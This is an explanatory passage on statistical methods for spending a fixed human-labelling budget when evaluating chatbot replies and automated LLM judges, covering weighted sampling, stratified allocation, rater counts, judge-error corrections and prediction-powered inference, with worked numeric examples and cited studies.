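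Mercor's results only partly support the idea that fields with scarce or expensive experts have the fewest tests. Healthcare has low coverage and highly paid experts, but much of the work is also physical, which would keep it out of tests for software. Lawyers are expensive too, yet the benchmarks cover many of their tasks. They cover hardly any of the tasks done by legal secretaries, whose work AI could affect just as much. Mercor found that coverage rises with the total wages paid in an occupation, which suggests that benchmark builders favour large markets, even if the experts cost more.

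Ease of checking may also matter. Mercor says that software engineering and research are heavily overrepresented in popular benchmarks, and a program can often check another program's output. But the map doesn't measure how hard each task is to judge, so it can't separate the effect of easy checking from that of the software market's size. It also counts test items, not human labels, so an AI company could still hold many private ratings in a field with few benchmarks.

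## How should a fixed labelling budget be spent?

A company that already runs a chatbot can sample from its real outputs, while benchmark builders have to guess what people will ask of an AI system. If the company has 100,000 replies and money for a few hundred labels, it has to decide which replies to label, how many raters each one needs, and whether an automated judge can supplement the human labels.

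### Sampling with known probabilities

The safest way to start is to label a random sample in which every output has the same chance of selection. The sample's average will differ from the average for all outputs only by chance, whatever the mix of clear and unclear cases.

The company may still want extra labels for some kinds of output. It can have them if it records each output's chance of getting a label and later weights the label by the inverse of that chance. A label for an output with one chance in ten counts ten times, because it stands for ten outputs. This is inverse-probability weighting:

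estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / λᵢ

The sum runs over the labelled outputs, N is the number of outputs in the pool, yᵢ is 1 if the judge was right on output i and 0 if it was wrong, and λᵢ is that output's labelling rate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters labelled 90% of the clear cases and 10% of the unclear ones. The judge was right on 513 of the labelled clear cases and 24 of the labelled unclear ones, so its raw accuracy on the labelled outputs was 92.6%. Weighting each count by dividing it by the fraction labelled gives 513/0.9 + 24/0.1 = 810 right out of 1,000, which is the true accuracy of 81%.

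The repaired figure is less precise than one from a plain random sample of 580 labels, because 40 of its 580 labels carry 40% of the weight. For a large pool with the same mixture, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be 3.1 points, about the same as for a plain random sample of 155.

As with a strict confidence threshold, weighting cannot correct for a kind of output that had no chance of being labelled. If raters see only the 600 clear cases, the company learns that the judge is right on 570 of them but learns nothing about the other 400, so the judge's true accuracy across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Giving every kind of output some chance of a label, even one in 50, solves this problem, but each label given at that rate then counts 50 times, so a few unusual ones can change the result.

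The λ in the formula also has to account for sampled outputs that never get labelled. If raters skip half of the unclear outputs they receive, the labelling rate for unclear outputs is half the sampling rate. Doubling the weights of the labelled ones corrects for this only if the skipped ones are similar. Passing skipped outputs to another rater is safer than adjusting for them afterwards.

### Dividing the labels between groups

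Once the company can sample groups at different rates, it can put more labels where they reduce the error most. Stratified allocation gives each group a number of labels in proportion to

group size × spread ÷ √(cost per label)

For a right-or-wrong verdict, the spread is √(a(1 − a)), where a is the judge's accuracy in the group. The spread is largest when accuracy is 50% and falls to zero at 100%, where the company would learn as much from one label as from a hundred.

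A group of size N with standard deviation S and n labels adds N²S²/n to the variance of the estimated total. One more label reduces this by about N²S²/n², or N²S²/(cn²) per dollar if a label costs c dollars. The budget is best spent when the last dollar reduces the variance by the same amount in every group, which makes n proportional to NS/√c. The square root arises because the benefit of each extra label falls with the square of n.

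In the example, the spread is 0.218 for the 600 clear outputs and 0.490 for the 400 unclear ones. Multiplying each spread by the number of outputs gives 131 and 196, so unclear outputs should get 60% of the labels. If each unclear label costs four times as much, the 196 is divided by two, the square root of four, to give 98. Unclear outputs then get 43% of the labels, which still takes 75% of the money. A higher cost therefore justifies labelling somewhat fewer unclear outputs, but not leaving them out.

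The gain at equal cost is useful but modest. A team that needs 200 labels with a plain random sample would need about 162 if it split them 60 to 40 between the two groups, in proportion to their sizes, and about 139 with the best split.

Nobody knows which outputs are unclear until people have judged them. As a cheap substitute, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends having several AI models label everything, treating their disagreement as a sign of ambiguity, and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. To measure accuracy, the company should also sample some texts on which the models agree, and weight both groups to account for their sampling rates. If disagreement turns out to be a poor guide to which outputs are unclear, the company loses some of the gain, but the result isn't biased because the sampling rates are known.

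The spreads are also unknown at first, but a small pilot sample can estimate them. Setting a minimum number of labels for each group helps in case the pilot makes a group look more uniform than it is. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the buyer knows the price of each automated judge but has to learn how noisy it is on each item. It proposes an algorithm that adjusts the allocation as results arrive.

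### More items or more raters?

A budget of 600 labels could cover 600 replies once or 200 replies three times. For estimating an average, the arithmetic favours 600 replies. Let V be the variance between items, R the variance between raters on the same item, k the number of raters per item and T the total number of labels. Then

variance of the average = (kV + R) / T

When the number of labels is fixed, assigning more raters to each reply increases the standard error of the average score. Suppose the budget is 600 labels, and the variance between replies and the variance between raters on the same reply are both 0.1. The standard error is then 1.8 percentage points with one rater per reply and 2.6 with three. An extra rater reduces the noise in one reply's label, but labelling a new reply instead reduces rater noise in the average by the same amount and also adds another item to the sample.

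Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that a team comparing the accuracy of two yes-or-no classifiers should collect a single label for each of more items, rather than follow the common practice of taking a majority vote on each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reported the same pattern in real ratings, where studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

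Single labels still distort a judge's measured accuracy. If raters are wrong on 10% of items at random, a judge that is 81% accurate will appear to be right 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 74.8% of the time. Errors at the same rate on every item move all judges' scores towards 50% without changing their order, but errors concentrated on unclear items can change it. Of the two judges compared earlier, A was better on clear outputs, and B was better overall because of its lead on unclear ones. If single raters label every clear output correctly but mislabel more than 35% of the unclear ones, A will score higher than B.

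Extra raters also make sense when items are expensive. If each new item costs c₁ to produce and each rating costs c₂, the best number of raters is

k = √((c₁ / c₂) × (R / V))

If V equals R, an expert-written question that costs $100 to write and $5 per rating should have four or five raters. Chatbot replies from a company's own logs cost almost nothing to collect, so one rater per reply is enough.

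Other studies recommend far more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven real datasets to simulate comparisons of two AI models, and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make the result more reproducible than using more items with fewer responses each. Pandita and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. The Decoder reports that they calibrated a simulator on five datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures, and found that the usual one to five raters per item often weren't enough for a reproducible comparison.

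The advice conflicts mainly because the aims differ. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, which describes the *Forest vs Tree* study, objects that a single winning label hides how divided the raters were. If 55% of people would call a reply toxic and a model has to predict that share, three raters are too few to estimate it, because the standard error is 29 percentage points. With 100 raters, it is 5. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that the best allocation depends on the objective, and that the case for more items rests on particular assumptions about comparing two systems. In the tenant's deposit example, one competent rater per reply is enough to check the legal deadline, but finding out whether tenants like the tone takes many raters.

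Rater habits increase the number of raters needed per item. A harsh rater is harsh on every item, so 1,000 labels from ten people contain less independent information than 1,000 labels from 1,000 people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) allowed for this, the budget needed for a significant result rose. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the DICES dataset and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

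A mixed design, with one label for most replies and three for a random subset, suits a company that doesn't yet know how much its raters disagree. The subset shows how large R is compared with V, and the company can use those figures to plan the next round. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* teaches the general method, which is to split the variation in scores into components and calculate how many items and raters are needed to reach a target.

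### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

The budget must also be divided between labels of different quality. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this division for training in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

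| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, the buyer can't afford enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so weak labels are more useful. With a large budget, weak labels only add errors. With a moderate budget, weak labels teach the model most of the task and correct labels teach it the rest. The 90% share of weak labels in the second row understates the role of the correct labels, which cost ten times as much each and took roughly half the money.

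The middle range of budgets seems to depend on the model. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten correct examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service would accept, so Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which weak labels helped. This favours label quality over quantity for the stronger models of 2026, at least on tasks that a model already partly knows. However, the weak labels came from a small AI model, and hurried crowd workers may make different mistakes.

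Choosing the correct labels by uncertainty gave 79% at the $257 budget instead of 77%. The difference is within the variation between repeated runs.

Later work has tried to use a small number of careful human labels to guide a much larger number of AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people checked preference pairs under strict rules, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decision themselves. AI models then labelled other pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team tested its reward model on the human labels and looked for similar new pairs, focusing on those the model had got wrong. It added up to eight new pairs for each mistake, up to four for a correct answer with a low probability (0.55), and only one for a correct answer with a high probability (0.9). About a million pairs went through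 this process, and the team then filtered tens of millions more automatically.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting 26 million pairs, and the model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks the team used. The method suits training, where the aim is to repair weaknesses, but these pairs, like other collections built from a model's failures, would make a poor sample for measuring accuracy.

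### Correcting an automated judge's pass rate

Suppose the company now lets an automated judge mark all 100,000 replies as acceptable or not, and the judge passes 70%. That figure includes the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge's pass rate is

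p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

because it passes some good outputs correctly and some bad ones by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A set of outputs with both human labels and the judge's verdicts, called the calibration set, supplies q₀ and q₁.

A dataset of clear cases can make this correction too small. If the company measures both rates on clear outputs and gets 0.95, the 70% pass rate corrects to 0.65/0.90, or 72%. If both rates are really 0.81 across all outputs, the corrected rate should be 0.51/0.62, or 82%. The correction based on clear outputs therefore removes only 2 of the 12 points of error.

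Lee and colleagues show that their formula still works when good outputs are more or less common in the calibration set than in use. But the judge must be as accurate on good outputs in the calibration set as in use, and the same holds for bad outputs. A calibration set made of clear cases breaks that condition. On the paper's poster, they propose correcting the judge's results separately for each group of outputs and then averaging across groups. This requires labels from every group, and the formula magnifies errors in groups where the judge is weak. When both rates are 0.60, as on the unclear outputs here, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected estimate.

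The same weakness appears when a company reuses one calibration set for several models. Suppose it measures q₀ = q₁ = 0.9 on replies from model A, of which 80% are good. Model B's replies are 82% good, but they are longer and the judge passes only 85% of the good ones. The judge passes 74% of A's replies and 71.5% of B's. Correcting both rates with A's calibration gives estimates of 80% and 77%, so B appears three points worse than A when it is actually two points better.

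Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test. He measures a judge's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the formula. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions the two values were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. The formula divides any mismatch between models by J, so a poor judge magnifies it. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration set, though this measurement uses up part of the saving from sharing.

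### Prediction-powered inference

A second method avoids estimating q₀ and q₁. People label a random sample of replies, the judge labels everything, and the company adjusts the judge's overall pass rate by the average difference between people and judge on the sample. In general form,

estimate = H + λ(P − Pₛ)

where H is the share that people passed in the sample, Pₛ is the share that the judge passed in the same sample, and P is the share that the judge passed among all the other outputs. (This λ is a tuning weight, not a labelling rate.) Setting λ to 1 gives prediction-powered inference. Setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

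If people pass 83% of the sampled replies, and the judge passes 71% of those replies and 70% of the rest, prediction-powered inference estimates an overall pass rate of 83 + (70 − 71) = 82%. The estimate is below 83% because the judge's verdicts indicate that the sample happened to contain slightly too many good replies.

A weak judge can add more noise than it removes, so a refined version of prediction-powered inference chooses the weight λ on the judge's verdicts that minimises the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity formula, and that for yes-or-no labels the refined version is as precise as any method of this kind can be. The table applies their formulas to the running example, with human labels for 200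 randomly chosen outputs, an unlimited supply of machine verdicts and a true pass rate of 82%.

| Method | Standard error if the judge is right 81% of the time | If it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 4.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |

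With the weaker judge, two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for their formula to beat using the same number of human labels directly, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. When q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the formula to help, and at 90% it helps only if between 17% and 83% of outputs are good.

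Prediction-powered inference requires human labels from a random sample of outputs. If people label only clear cases, where the judge is 95% accurate and its pass rate differs from theirs by about 3 points, the correction moves the judge's 70% pass rate only to 73%, which is hardly an improvement. If the company samples some groups more heavily, it has to apply inverse-probability weights to both the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the same outputs.

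Companies can often choose between judges at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to several judges and calculates how many verdicts to buy from each. Its best plan relies on cheap judges when the budget is small and shifts to more expensive, more accurate ones as the budget grows.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that the saving has a ceiling. However many machine verdicts a company buys, n human labels can do the work of at most

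n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts. Their main theorem says that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

The result applies to methods whose estimates are right on average, when scores are yes-or-no and outputs are sampled uniformly at random. Dorner and colleagues apply it to new models that are better than the available judges, on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

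The table above has one judge on each side of the condition. The weaker judge agrees with people on 81% of replies, just below the share of replies that are good (82%). At best, it makes 200 labels as useful as about 273 would be without a judge. The stronger judge agrees with people on 95%, so the limit of two doesn't apply, and 200 labels become as useful as about 700.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save human labels. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that passes a random 90% of all outputs without reading them reaches 82% agreement, the same as the two random stampers near the start. Its average pass rate is right, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

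In tests on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain, to slightly above two for a model only 5% less accurate than the judge.

Dorner and colleagues list ways around their limit. Stratified sampling can do somewhat better, though in their tests of leading models it rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary stratified sampling. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model raises the ceiling from a factor of two to a factor of four. Checking an output can also be much easier than producing it, for example when a program can test another program's output. Even a factor of two saves a lot of money on an expert-labelled medical dataset, but the company still has to hire doctors.

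In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied what a judge can establish without human labels. If outputs are either right or wrong, the judge can rank models correctly, provided that it is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one and has the same error rates for every model. The models' true scores remain unknown. With three or more grades, even the ranking generally cannot be determined without further assumptions, because different patterns of judging errors can produce the same grades from differently ranked models. The assumption of equal error rates fails badly in Fiedler's biology data.

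### Choosing which items to use for checking a judge

Some companies want to know how closely a judge follows human ratings before they trust it. A small random sample gives an answer that is right on average but can be far off in any one draw. Unell and colleagues designed Metric Match to avoid the unlucky draws. It works in four steps:

1. The judge and several other AI models rate every item.
2. The program measures how well the judge's ratings correlate with the other models' across the whole set.
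3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the company can afford, and keeps the one in which that correlation is closest to the figure for the whole set.
4. People rate the items in that subset, and the company measures the judge against them.

The method assumes that a subset typical for comparing the judge with other models is also typical for comparing it with people. Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than random selection's, and it beat random selection in 84% of the comparisons. It needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. In the medical example, the saving of $1,041.67 amounts to 25 labels at $41.67 each.

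Unell and colleagues accept some bias to reduce total error. Their method's advantage over random selection was smaller, with a win rate of 65%, when the question was only whether a judge exceeds a set standard. The method would help least where AI models make the same mistakes, since their agreement with each other would then be a poor guide to their agreement with people. Drawing all 20 candidates at random limits the harm, because no kind of item is excluded in advance.

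### When may a judge replace the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test for whether a company can replace human labellers with an LLM judge, which a correlation of 0.7 doesn't settle. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the rest.

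Suppose the judge gives a 4 to the tenancy reply that three raters marked 4, 4 and 1. When the third rater is left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither. When the first rater is left out, the remaining marks are 4 and 1. The judge and the first rater each match one of them, and this counts as a success for both.

The test compares the judge's success rate with each rater's, after subtracting an allowance from the rater's rate because people cost more. If the judge succeeds on 75% of items, the rater succeeds on 80% and the allowance is 15 points, the judge leads by 75% to 65%. A significance test, corrected for comparing several raters, checks whether the lead could be due to chance. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

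This test keeps every rater's view, unlike a comparison with a majority label. In trials of six AI models on ten datasets, the commercial models passed on eight of the datasets. But the standard depends on the raters. Those who agree poorly with each other are easy to match, so a pass doesn't prove that the judge is good.

The result also depends on which items are in the sample. When the judge and every rater give an item the same label, they score equally, and the allowance puts the judge ahead. Suppose a judge trails the raters by 5 points on clear items and 40 on unclear ones. On a representative sample with 40% unclear items, it trails by 19 points and fails if the allowance is 15. On the selected dataset of 580 outputs, where only 7% are unclear, it would trail by about 7 points and probably pass.

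### What a dataset should report

A reader can correct many of these errors, or at least put bounds on them, if the dataset's builders publish how they chose and treated the items. The entries below are for an invented project that sampled 400 of 100,000 replies.

| What to report | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rule | 160 of the 60,000 replies on which three AI models agreed, and 240 of the other 40,000 | Weight each label by 375 or 167 |
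| Skips | Raters skipped 4 replies in the first group and 31 in the second; second raters labelled 20 of these | See that 15 labels are missing, and work out how far they could move the result |
| Ties | Raters could call a tie and did so on 48 replies | Calculate agreement with and without ties |
| Removed items | 6 replies cut off in mid-sentence and 9 with split votes, published separately | Put the split votes back |
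| Individual labels | Every rater's label, under a code number, with three raters for a random 100 replies | Separate harsh raters from contested replies, and try another rule for merging labels |
| Results by clarity | The judge is right on 95% of clear replies and 60% of unclear ones | Recalculate accuracy for a different mixture |

Individual labels are more useful if the form also lets raters mark every answer they find reasonable. For an automated judge, the report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model it graded, and a margin of error that accounts for the sizes of both the calibration set and the test set. When Lee and colleagues accounted for both sizes in six chatbots' win rates, the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

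Builders should define "clear" by how much several raters agreed, not by the judge's own confidence. Only a random subset needs several raters, which adds 200 labels in the invented project. A company whose replies are half clear and half unclear could then work out, without buying any labels to measure accuracy, that the same judge would be right on about 78% of them.
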